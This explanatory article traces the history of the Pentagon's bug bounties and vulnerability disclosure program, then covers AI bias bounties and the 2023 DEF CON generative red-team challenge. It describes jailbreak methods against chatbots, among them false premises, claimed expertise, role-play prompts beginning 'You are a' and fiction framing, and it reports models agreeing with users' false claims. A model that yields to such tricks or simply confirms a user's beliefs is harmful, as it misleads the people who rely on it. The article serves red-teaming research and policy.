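# From Hack the Pentagon to crowdsourced AI testing: the precedents for the Pentagon's AI bias bounties and red-team exercises

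## Hack the Pentagon and the Vulnerability Disclosure Program

The practice of inviting a crowd to find faults, and paying for them, comes from computer security. The Pentagon began applying it to its own websites in 2016 through a program called Hack the Pentagon. The team that started the program, the Defense Digital Service (DDS), became part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022. In 2024 the CDAO ran exercises in which outsiders, and later military clinicians, looked for bias and other failures in large language models (LLMs). The spring exercise offered a financial bounty, according to the CDAO release reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In the fall, more than 200 participants compared three popular models for use in military medicine and produced over 800 findings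 of possible bias or vulnerability, as the Defense Health Agency reported in *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence conducted the fall exercise, according to Defense One (2025).

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit, such as reading private data or shutting down a service. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report under agreed rules. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) lets anyone report vulnerabilities at any time without fear of prosecution, usually for no pay. Both need triage, the first check of incoming reports for validity, duplication and severity. Red-teaming is a broader term for trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. Red-teaming an LLM often means writing prompts, and a jailbreak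 is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block.

### Permission to hack

Before 2016, a stranger who found a security hole in a Pentagon website had no clearly lawful way to report it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits obtaining information from a protected computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding the authorization given, so a well-meaning tester without permission risked prosecution. Researchers also feared lawsuits over a site's copyright protections, according to Nextgov's *Carter Announces Program for Hackers to Disclose DOD Web Vulnerabilities* (2016). *Considering a Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, by the law firm Wiley, cites a Commerce Department agency's survey in which 60% of the researchers who responded feared legal proceedings if they disclosed their work. The hackers whom the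 Pentagon approached asked the government to keep them off watch lists and to set clear limits so that they would not accidentally stray into secure servers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The technologist convincing the Pentagon to love hackers*.

The department's own lawyers were also reluctant. Alex Romero, the security chief of the Defense Media Activity, which owned the sites the pilot later tested, had asked about a bug bounty some seven months earlier and was told "Oh, hell no," he recalls in *‘Drive It Like You Stole It’*, an oral history by the security company Duo. That changed when Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the DDS in November 2015 to bring technologists from private industry into the department for limited tours of duty. Lisa Wiswell, who managed Hack the Pentagon, drafted a memo for Carter's signature that ordered the program to go ahead. Wiswell describes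 the program as a legal device for giving people "authorization to do something that is otherwise a felony".

Participants received legal consent to use only specific hacking techniques against specific websites, and the department kept its critical, mission-facing systems out of the program. The Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) later explained to other organizations that testing is much less likely to violate the Act if the owner describes in plain terms which systems people may test and by which methods, and the testing stays within those terms. An owner can authorize testing only on its own systems, however, so an organization that keeps its data on a cloud company's servers may have no power to authorize an attack on them.

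Vetting made the arrangement acceptable inside the government. Participants had to be US persons and could not appear on the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organizations. Those who submitted a qualifying report then faced a basic criminal background screening. According to CHIPS's *“Hack the Pentagon” Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016), published on a Navy website, they could decline the screening and lose only the bounty payment. The Washington Times (2016), which reported criticism of the check, overstated the restriction when it said experts "with sketchy pasts" need not apply.

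The department also hired HackerOne, a San Francisco firm that runs bug bounties for businesses, to act as an intermediary with the hackers. HackerOne registered the participants and hired a subcontractor for the background checks. Its involvement helped calm fears that the Pentagon was compiling a database of hackers, according to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, a report by the U.S. Digital Service, the White House technology team to which the DDS belonged. The rules were clear, but some participants still argued. Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, recalls in the Duo history that some who obtained a credential or token wanted to use it to move deeper into the network and show how serious the vulnerability was. Moussouris and others had to talk them out of it, and nobody was sued or arrested.

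### The 2016 pilot

The department approved the pilot in January 2016, signed the HackerOne contract in March and opened registration on 31 March. Moussouris had advised the organizers to test their own sites first, and Wiswell recruited the military's offensive cyber units to do this. Hacking began on 18 April against five public websites: defense.gov, dodlive.mil, dvidshub.net, myafn.net and dimoc.mil. The first report came in after 13 minutes. Within six hours there were nearly 200, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*.

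Each report went to HackerOne's platform, where triage removed duplicates and other noise before the department's staff saw the rest. Only the first person to report a vulnerability could earn a bounty for it. According to AFP's *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016), David Dworken, an 18-year-old who had just finished high school, found real flaws but received nothing because others had already reported them. Valid reports went to the Defense Media Activity, which had a repair team on standby to fix flaws almost as fast as they were reported. The DDS held daily calls with everyone responsible for the sites and had a procedure for attacks on systems outside the permitted five. HackerOne paid between $100 and $15,000 per finding and had until 10 June to make the last payment.

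These programs depend on vulnerability reports that another person can check. A good report lists the steps for exploiting the flaw, and a triager repeats them to see whether they work. Repeating the steps can also test a repair. In Hack the Army 3.0, a later bounty, Army staff checked each fix by recreating the original attack, then either closed the report or sent the fix back, according to an interview published by HackerOne.

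The pilot ended on 12 May. The Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) lists 1,410 participants, 1,189 reports, 138 valid and unique vulnerabilities, and a total cost of $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. About 250 people, fewer than one in five of those who registered, submitted a report. Over the 24 days, a report arrived every 29 minutes on average.

About 12% of the reports were valid and unique. The other 88% included duplicates like Dworken's, which described real vulnerabilities that someone else had found first. The fact sheet does not separate duplicates from mistaken reports. Reviewers had to read more than eight reports for each one that led to a repair.

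The $150,000 contract works out to about $1,090 per valid finding. Carter, presenting the results on 17 June, said that the usual procedure, hiring an outside firm for a security audit and vulnerability assessment, would have cost more than $1 million. By those figures, the bounty cost about 15% as much as an audit. But the $1 million is the department's own estimate, which the U.S. Digital Service repeats without a breakdown. The $150,000 also leaves out the hours that lawyers, DDS staff, military testers and the repair team put in, although an audit would have needed some of those too.

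An audit firm also works through a system to an agreed plan and can report which parts it examined and found sound, whereas a bounty's results depend on what the participants happened to look for. The pilot covered only public websites. Carter acknowledged this limit in November in the Department of Defense's *Building on the Lessons Learned from Hacking the Pentagon*, where he contrasted the next bounty's targets with "simply static websites that aren't operationally significant".

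A count of findings also doesn't measure the risk removed. One vulnerability that exposes a database of personnel records can matter more than a hundred that let someone deface a page. The payments give a rough idea of how serious the findings were. The 138 findings earned about $75,000, or $543 on average. If even one of them earned the top payment of $15,000, the other 137 averaged less than $440. Severity was probably only one factor in the price, but most of the vulnerabilities were most likely minor and a few were serious.

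Better evidence for the pilot is that the department's earlier penetration tests had missed these 138 vulnerabilities. In such tests, people hired or employed by a system's owner try to break into it. Romero had run them on the sites beforehand to avoid embarrassment. "We thought we were pretty good, but it turns out we weren't," he told Duo. Nobody commissioned the $1 million audit for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the vulnerabilities it would have found.

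### From a 24-day event to a standing program

A bounty with fixed dates and targets gives people no way to report a flaw they find in another website or outside those dates. Alex Rice, a founder of HackerOne, says in the Duo history that the company raised this problem while planning the pilot and, at the last minute, persuaded the department to add a disclosure channel. Romero describes the lack of such a channel as a "huge, gaping hole" in the department's defenses. After the September 11 attacks, the government had urged citizens to report anything suspicious, but its websites carried banners warning outsiders to stay away.

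Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed a department-wide vulnerability disclosure policy on 21 November 2016. It was the first of its kind in the federal government, and the department consulted the Justice Department's criminal division while writing it, according to *DoD, Army Ramp Up Cybersecurity Measures With New Initiatives* (Cronk, 2016). The policy lets anyone in the world report a vulnerability in any of the department's public websites at any time, without registering for an event or passing a background check. The department does not pay for these reports, but researchers may receive public credit if it agrees.

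The rules limit testing to the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. Researchers may not remove data, overload a system to knock it offline, trick employees into giving up passwords, or publish a finding without written permission. They also may not submit large numbers of poor reports, a restriction Federal News Network noted at the launch.

Participants in the pilot had the Department of Defense's consent, but the *DoD Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2016), in a revision that cites figures from September 2020, expressly grants no authorization to enter any system. The department instead promises not to start or recommend a prosecution or lawsuit against a researcher who followed the rules, and to tell law enforcement or a civil plaintiff that the researcher did so. The Justice Department's framework allows for more protection, suggesting that an owner might declare such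 testing "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Another agency or company whose system the researcher touched can still take legal action. In May 2022 the Justice Department reduced the remaining risk by directing federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, though the directive does not stop private lawsuits.

The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), a forensics and cybersecurity agency within the Air Force, runs the Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Researchers file reports through HackerOne's portal, describing the type of flaw, the affected software, the steps to reproduce it and the possible harm. DC3 acknowledges each report within one business day, investigates it, and sends valid findings on for repair. The department warns in its policy that fixes may take longer than researchers expect because some systems support operations in combat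 zones. At first, DC3 and the headquarters that defends the department's networks handled all valid reports manually. A tracking system called the Vulnerability Report Management Network replaced this manual process in the summer of 2018, according to a DC3 release marking its 45,000th report.

In January 2021 the department extended the program from websites to every publicly accessible information system it owns, adding networks, radio-frequency communications, internet-connected devices and industrial control systems. PortSwigger's *US Department of Defense expands vulnerability disclosure program* reported the change when it became public in May. The table below draws on the U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon* for the first year, the policy text for 2020, and publications from the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) after that, chiefly its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) and its monthly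 bulletin, *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026).

| Date | Reports since launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | nearly 3,000 | U.S. Digital Service |
| September 2020 | more than 24,000 | Department of Defense |
| February 2023 | 45,000 | DoD Cyber Crime Center |
| End of 2025 | 58,436 | DoD Cyber Crime Center |
| April 2026 | 59,698 | DoD Cyber Crime Center |

Reports came in fastest between September 2020 and February 2023, at roughly 720 a month. The program expanded to new kinds of systems during that period. In 2025 DC3 counted 4,456 new reports, or about 370 a month. The slowdown could mean that fewer easily found vulnerabilities remain or that fewer people are looking for them, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

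DC3 labels these totals "vulnerabilities", but they count submissions. By April 2026 it had processed 33,086 actionable reports, a little over half of all submissions, from 5,749 researchers. That share is far higher than the pilot's 12%, but "actionable" may not mean the same as "valid and unique". The figures also need caution because the actionable total rose by 1,251 between the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026) and the April bulletin, while submissions rose by only 717. DC3 must have been working through older reports or counting them differently.

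### Defense contractors

Much of the department's sensitive work is on private contractors' computers, which the 2016 policy did not cover. In April 2021, the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency began a twelve-month trial for companies that volunteered their public-facing systems. Researchers submitted 1,019 reports, and the companies fixed more than 400 vulnerabilities, which according to DC3 saved taxpayers an estimated $61 million. Friedman (2024) reported in *Pentagon formally launches vulnerability disclosure program for defense companies* that a free, voluntary and permanent program followed in April 2024.

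Estimates of money saved deserve even more suspicion than Carter's. The DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) published its assumptions for 2025 in *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026). Researchers submitted 231 reports that year, of which 128 were actionable. DC3 assumed that an attacker would exploit each vulnerability once a year, and took the cost of an attack from industry surveys. The estimated saving is $2 million if the company catches the attacker early and $97.7 million if every attack ends in a breach, so the result depends largely on how far attackers are assumed to get. The contractor program is also small, with 1,054 submissions since launch and eight in April 2026, according to another DC3 bulletin (2026).

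Setting up a vulnerability disclosure program is now standard advice. On 15 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance for software suppliers on how to do so, including language to protect researchers from legal action (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

### Later bounties

The department kept paying for focused searches as well. Hack the Army opened for registration on the day Carter signed the disclosure policy, with about 500 vetted researchers and a harder target, live recruiting sites and the databases behind them. Hack the Air Force followed in May and June 2017, and a 17-year-old submitted 30 vulnerabilities. Two standing contracts let any part of the department order its own bounty. HackerOne's contract covered public websites, while Synack supplied a smaller group of closely vetted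 researchers for sensitive internal systems. The department later added a third firm, Bugcrowd. According to a HackerOne announcement, service members and contractor staff could take part in at least one of these bounties but could not collect rewards.

By October 2022 the program had run more than 40 bounties and had a standard schedule, which *The Hack the Pentagon Bug Bounty Playbook* (2022), from the Defense Digital Service (DDS), divides into three four-week blocks. The first is for agreeing on scope and rules and training the system's owner to use the reporting portal. In the second, researchers attack the system while its owner makes repairs and the DDS monitors the reports and the remaining prize money. The third is for reviewing results and finishing the repairs. Participants had flagged more than 2,100 vulnerabilities by March 2023, according to The Hill's *DOD launches website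 to accompany ‘Hack the Pentagon’ program* (2023).

A four-week bounty leaves a system without paid scrutiny for the rest of the year, even if its software keeps changing. To close that gap on its own websites, the CDAO, which by then housed the DDS, announced a year-long bounty on 14 December 2023, with an option to extend it (*Continuous Bounty*, 2023). Bugcrowd ran it with invited researchers, and the CDAO planned to admit the public later. The first targets were dds.mil, hackthepentagon.mil and code.mil. The contract also included a rapid-response service. When a critical vulnerability appeared in widely used software, Bugcrowd could have researchers searching for it across all of the department's public-facing systems in under 72 hours. Within months, the CDAO was also offering bounties for finding bias in a language model.

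## The 2023 Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON

### Twitter's bias bounty

A bias bounty pays people for demonstrating bias in an AI system rather than for finding security holes. In 2021 Twitter held what it called the industry's first, targeting the software that cropped photos to fit users' feeds. The software had learned from recordings of people's eye movements to predict where a person would look first in a picture, and it cropped around that spot. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, noticed that it favored Madland's face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests. Twitter's researchers then confirmed that the algorithm tended to favor white people over Black people and women over men, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). The company began moving away from automatic cropping in May 2021.

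Rumman Chowdhury, who directed Twitter's machine learning ethics team, wanted outsiders to look for harms that the company's study had missed. Chowdhury had thought of a contest three years earlier while attending DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The team arranged to announce the winners there at the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. HackerOne, which had run the Hack the Pentagon pilot, took the entries and paid the prizes. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) credits security researchers and hackers in general as its inspiration but doesn't mention the Pentagon. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organization that followed the contest, lists the Department of Defense among the users of bug bounties in its work on whether the method suits algorithmic harm.

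Entrants received the cropping model and its code on 30 July and had a week to argue that it caused some harm. Their submissions were harder to score than security reports. Twitter's judges could rerun the code, much as security reviewers rerun a reported attack, but they still had to decide whether a lopsided crop hurt anyone, and how badly. Kyra Yee, a research engineer on the team, told Tech Brew that "different people think different things are harmful."

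Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reported that the scoring rubric covered the type of harm, its severity and the number of users affected. Entrants could earn more by explaining how the bias would hurt a community, or by covering more than one marginalized group. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League welcomed those additions but objected to rewarding entrants for the number of users affected. Trans people are a small share of the population, so the rubric gave entrants a reason to look for bias against other groups instead.

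Eight entries had arrived by the last evening and about 32 by the next morning, which left the team less than 48 hours to grade them. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize for finding that the algorithm favored young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs, and that it favored emojis with lighter skin and, in memes, English text over Arabic script. The five prizes totaled $7,000. The rubric evidently left out some of what its designers valued, because the team improvised "honorable mentions" for entries that exposed something important but scored too low.

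### Bringing in the vendors

The idea of testing generative AI in the same room came from Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded the AI Village. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell recalls setting up image generators at DEF CON in August 2022 and showing visitors 1,000 pictures of "surgeons" and 1,000 of "nurses" to demonstrate the models' bias. Visitors enjoyed breaking the models, and Cattell began planning a larger event. The closest precedent for that event was a lab at DEF CON's BioHacking Village, where Beau Woods had persuaded a wary medical device industry to let hackers examine its products. Woods gave Cattell the lab's notes and documents.

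The lab let hackers look for any kind of flaw and immediately reported each one to the manufacturer. Cattell instead chose a capture-the-flag contest because beginners could start with easy puzzles. In this format, players pick puzzles from a board and earn points for solving them. The planners also dropped images in favor of text, which they thought was less likely to disturb people.

A few AI companies had shown interest in the challenge before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but none did afterwards. Users were publishing jailbreaks and embarrassing answers without warning the companies first, and the companies' lawyers and press officers saw little difference between those users and Cattell's hackers. By the end of January 2023, the AI Village had decided to cancel the challenge.

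Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan with a trial at the SXSW festival in March. Students from Houston Community College tried to make an open-source model misbehave. A software bug prevented any grading, but the students enjoyed the trial, and an official from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attended. The office liked the event because it matched the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the office's five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. With White House support, the companies' leaders agreed to take part, and the organizers announced the event on 4 May.

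The companies obtained agreements that participants would not know which company's model they were using and that the organizers would wait six months after DEF CON before disclosing their findings. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

Chowdhury, who had left Twitter, led the design of the challenges and that year founded Humane Intelligence with Jutta Williams, who had helped run the Twitter bounty. The organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, describes Humane Intelligence as supplying staff to AI companies that want their products reviewed. One of the event's three organizers was therefore offering services to the industry whose models it was testing.

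A second trial, at Howard University on 18 July, tested the grading. Participants got about 10,000 responses from the model in an hour and submitted a few hundred. The organizers needed about one grader for every five players. Cattell found that one person could sort the submissions but that final grades required several people. Cattell could not grade some submissions at all because of lacking the right cultural background.

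### Format and results

The event ran for two and a half days in August 2023. Its 2,244 participants included 220 students whom SeedAI flew in from 18 states. They tested LLMs from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI on a platform that the data company Scale AI built. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges in random order. One challenge was to extract a credit card number the organizers had hidden in the system. Others were to make the model get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range, give instructions for secretly following someone, or state that one group of people was worth less than another.

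Participants who believed they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and human graders accepted or rejected it and awarded points. The platform's record proved that the model had produced the text, so graders only had to decide whether it met the challenge. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Unlike hackers in a bug bounty, participants were not paid for each finding.

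The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them, and graders accepted 2,702 as successful. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* mistakenly gives 2,702 as the number of submissions. The table combines the article's success rates with the conversation counts from the slides.

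| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Do mathematics wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a geographic landmark | 1,069 | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently ("overcorrection") | 191 | 40% |
| Rank one group of people below another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights abuses | 529 | 20% |

These percentages show how often graders agreed with participants who thought they had made a model fail. They are not the models' failure rates, because they leave out every conversation that a participant gave up on. For example, if participants submitted half of the 1,668 mathematics conversations, a 76% acceptance rate would mean that the models failed in 38% of all 1,668.

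Across all 21 challenges, 15.5% of conversations ended in an accepted submission. That rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because participants were trying to cause errors and could send several messages to do so. Persistence did not seem to help much. By Cattell's count, accepted conversations averaged 8.68 turns, compared with 10.29 for all conversations. Cattell advises anyone repeating the event to limit turns in the easier challenges, so that players try many approaches instead of pressing one.

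The low rates for bias have two possible explanations. The companies may have trained their models more carefully against open bigotry than against bad arithmetic. Graders may also have been stricter about bias, because they had to debate whether an answer was prejudiced but could check a sum with a calculator. When one participant got a model to state that doctors have more value than other professions, the judges split. Some thought the answer described the profession's usefulness to society. Chowdhury, who was one of the judges, thought it ranked people, since "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

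Participants also spent little time on bias. The three challenges most directly about demographic groups (ranking them, stereotyping them and overcorrecting for them) drew 1,684 conversations, fewer than a tenth of the total, while the challenge involving a hidden credit card number drew 2,350.

### False premises and role play

The best-known trick, telling a model to "ignore the previous instruction," failed in all 580 attempts, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Developers can train a model to resist a familiar phrase, but a question with a false assumption looks like any other question. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the model replied that it led the world because of its large reserves of high-quality ore. A correct answer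 had to begin by disputing the ranking. The organizers' analysis attributes such errors to the models' training to be helpful and agreeable, which favors accepting the premise.

Claims of expertise worked similarly. CyberScoop reported that Peyton Kennedy told a model he was a historian with a PhD and kept insisting that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence" until the model agreed. People who mean no harm can get the same result. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (Iyengar, 2024) quotes a participant who asked whether, if it is acceptable to be cisgender, it is "not ok to be transgender". The model answered that it was not. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm what their users already believe.

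That conclusion is plausible, but the contest did not compare techniques on equal terms. In several of the 21 challenges, participants could win by getting the model to make any false statement. A false premise suits that task but is much less useful for extracting a credit card number. Axios and ITPro Today report success rates for some of the known tricks but not for false premises, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

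Accounts of the event differ on whether role play worked. ITPro Today reported that the models mostly resisted requests to act as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. The executive summary of the organizers' transparency report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and "write a story" among the successful strategies. Figures from Axios help reconcile these accounts by showing that role play worked, but at a low rate. Participants made 2,413 attempts with prompts that began "You are a", a common way of assigning a role, and 9.8% of them (about 236) succeeded.

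The kind of role probably also mattered. Tillson Galloway, a PhD student, asked a model to play an actor playing Hitler in a musical and received a love song about the Holocaust. Another participant had a model write a story in which Ronald Reagan was a Soviet spy, then asked for it "in the style of a news story". Both requests resemble ordinary creative writing, whereas the grandmother prompt was already famous. A company that blocked every request for fiction would also block many harmless users.

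All these rates describe models from the summer of 2023, not current ones. Later contests have mostly tested whether AI agents resist harmful instructions. In a 2025 competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4%, according to Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it. That rate is lower than the DEF CON figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because Gray Swan counted attempts rather than conversations and the tasks were different. NIST, the US standards institute, helped analyze data from another Gray Swan contest, in which more than 400 participants broke each of 13 leading models at least once. The factual weakness that DEF CON exposed most clearly has also appeared in other research. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes how researchers nudged models into inventing film scenes, which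 the models then filled with accurate historical detail.

### The case for and against public red-teaming

The transparency report, written by people from Humane Intelligence, the AI Village, Google and Cohere and published in April 2024, openly describes the data's limits. The published conversations do not identify the vendors. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection, so an average across them does not accurately describe any one product. The contest also covered only text.

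The companies came because their models would be anonymous, but anonymity also removed much of the pressure to improve them. Outsiders can't tell from the DEF CON data whose model failed or whether anyone fixed it. Researchers did gain a large collection of real conversations, and Humane Intelligence later used the data in a contest, with $10,000 in prizes, to predict from a prompt whether a model would give a false or biased answer.

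By then red-teaming had become government policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times and required developers of the most advanced models to report their red-teaming results. Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed how companies and researchers practiced it and found little agreement on its purpose, what to test or what should happen afterwards. They argued that offering red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", which looks protective but does little to improve safety. Microsoft's red team conceded part of this in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledging "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work.

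The organizers reply that private testing is worse, because a company that tests its own model decides both what counts as a failure and whether one occurred. A small team also lacks the knowledge that a crowd brings. Andreas Haupt, a German-speaking doctoral student, found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English. Carlos Moreno, who leads a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa, asked about the Oklahoma politician William H. Murray. The model praised Murray's supposed support of Native Americans and didn't mention his part in passing segregation laws. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that red-teaming at scale is something "you just can't do internally".

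Both findings required someone who knew what the right answer looked like. They are the best evidence for inviting the public, but they are anecdotes. To show that a crowd finds more than professionals do, someone would have to give both groups the same models for the same number of hours.

Some supporters would not base their case on the number of flaws found. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by the research institute Data & Society and AVID, a group that catalogs AI failures, also values public events for teaching people how AI systems fail and for putting communities' concerns first. AVID's members had written most of the challenges for the SXSW trial, so they were defending a method they helped create. An event can meet those aims without making any model safer, so a sponsor who wants safer models must measure success differently.

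The AI Village changed its approach within a year. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, it described the 2023 contest as a hunt for "single examples of the model behaving poorly" and asked participants in the next event for full reports on a model's flaws.

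## The 2024 bounties for AI bias and model flaws

Between the two DEF CON contests, the Pentagon held a bias bounty of its own. In July 2023, the CDAO began looking for a company to run it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs* (2023). The office wanted a vendor to recruit and vet researchers, judge their submissions and suggest ways to reduce any bias they found. It also expected the vendor to prepare the department to run such bounties itself.

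### The Pentagon's bias bounty

The contest opened on 29 January 2024. The CDAO's Responsible AI division sponsored it, the software company ConductorAI ran it with Bugcrowd, and the DDS advised, according to the launch release published by HSToday (2024). The closing date was 27 February in the release but 11 March on the event's website, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots*. Any member of the public in the United States could enter, even without knowing how to code.

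Entrants typed prompts into a chat window connected to an open-source LLM. The prompts had to describe "conceivable but notional DoD use cases", meaning tasks the military might give a chatbot, with invented people and facts. Entrants could click a button in the window to report an answer they considered biased. The first 35 people with five valid findings qualified for a second round, where they competed for most of the money.

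The prize fund was $24,000, the largest among the five bias bounty programs found by the survey *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). The survey lists prizes of $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000 for the top three and $250 for people who passed the qualifying round. Those sums add up to $24,000 if the other 32 finalists received $250 each.

In its call for vendors, the CDAO had defined bias broadly, as systematic errors that an AI system makes because of incorrect assumptions. The contest used a narrower, legal definition. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* quotes the brief for entrants, which said bias occurs when "the algorithm outputs a disproportionate impact on a certain federally protected class". Protected classes include race, sex, pregnancy, age, disability, religion and veteran status. A chatbot that always recommended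 the first supplier on a list would be biased under the broad definition but not under the contest's.

The brief also described AI bias as "prejudice or unfair inaccuracies" in a model's behavior. One insulting answer could show prejudice, but a disproportionate impact appears only across many decisions, so the two descriptions left room for disagreement about how much evidence a report needed.

The CDAO does not appear to have published the number of findings or said what it changed because of them. If all 35 places in the second round were filled, the organizers must have accepted at least 175 findings in the first. ConductorAI's founder, Zach Long, called the partnership "highly successful" in a Bugcrowd announcement, but Bugcrowd was advertising bias testing as a new commercial service. The CDAO later called the spring exercise "valuable" in a release reprinted by OrangeSlices AI. Healthcare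 IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* identifies that exercise as the bias bounty and places it in the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program (CAIRT), which also included the medical exercise that fall. The CDAO had said a second bias bounty would soon follow, but Kucenko and colleagues looked for it in November 2024 and found nothing.

### The winner's account

The fullest description of the contest comes from its winner, Keith Hoodlet, a security professional then working at the software platform GitHub. In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, Hoodlet (2024) describes submitting 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to treat superior officers as men, often replying "yes, sir!" It assigned human resources work to women and software development to men. Hoodlet also had it choose people for officer training, decide whose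 whistleblower complaints to escalate and recommend companies for contracts. When a proposal included details of the chief executive, the model regularly chose companies led by men with traditionally English names.

In one test, the model had to select participants for medical research. It favored young men even though the prompt told it to choose a diverse group. Hoodlet concluded that written instructions can't remove a bias learned from training data, and that developers must curate the data instead. The test supports the claim about instructions, at least for this model, but curating the data may not be the only remedy, because developers also train models further after the initial training.

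Hoodlet's main complaint was that reviewers rejected some findings during triage because the model had hedged its answer with words such as "may" or "likely". For example, Hoodlet considered it biased to describe women as "likely to be caretakers in the home", but the reviewers did not. Their position is defensible if the answer described a population, since a statement about averages can be true, but much harder to defend if the model used the average to decide which woman should get a job.

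Other findings passed the reproduction check, but the client then ruled, without explanation, that the output contained no bias. About a dozen more got one priority rating from Bugcrowd and a higher one from ConductorAI. When Hoodlet asked Bugcrowd to correct the difference, the findings were marked "Not Applicable". These are one entrant's recollections, and the organizers have not published their side. But Hoodlet had won and praised the organizers for attempting something new, so resentment is an unlikely motive for the criticism.

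ConductorAI changed some of the rules before the second round to steer entrants toward the findings it wanted. Hoodlet began changing one detail of a prompt at a time and recording the results. Reports moved through triage faster after Hoodlet's recordings also showed reviewers how to restore a prompt's lost formatting.

In a debriefing, Hoodlet urged the companies to communicate more openly and to announce when they had seen enough of one type of finding. The contest was open to people without technical skills, but a security researcher's habits clearly helped. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners of the public bias bounties mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI.

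### A better test for bias

To show that the findings were reproducible, Hoodlet repeated the selection ten times. The model chose the same three of five people each time, and Hoodlet put the probability of this happening at random at less than 0.06%. The correct probability is one in a billion. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that nine later random selections all match the first is (1/10)^9. Hoodlet doesn't show the calculation behind 0.06%. The figure may have a misplaced decimal point, because the chance that one particular person appears in all ten selections is (3/5)^10, or about 0.6%.

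Either number rules out random choice, but a fair selection isn't random either. A recruiter who thinks three applicants are the strongest should name the same three every time, and a model that always took the first three names on the list would also repeat its choice. The repetition shows that the model is consistent, but not why it prefers those three. An operator can also set a model to give its most probable answer each time, and then ten repetitions provide almost no more information than one.

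To find the reason, a tester has to change the attribute and keep everything else the same. Suppose five records describe similarly qualified officers, and one mentions a pregnancy. The tester asks the model 100 times to choose three officers, shuffling the list each time and moving the mention of pregnancy so that it appears in each record 20 times. If pregnancy makes no difference, the pregnant officer should be chosen about 60 times.

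The table uses invented numbers to compare this with simple repetition. In the repeated test, the pregnant officer always comes fourth on the list and has the second-weakest record.

| How the imaginary model chooses | Times it picks the pregnant officer: same prompt repeated 100 times | Times it picks the pregnant officer: attribute swapped and order shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first three names | 0 | about 60 |
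| Takes the three strongest records | 0 | 60 |
| Always rejects the pregnant officer | 0 | 0 |

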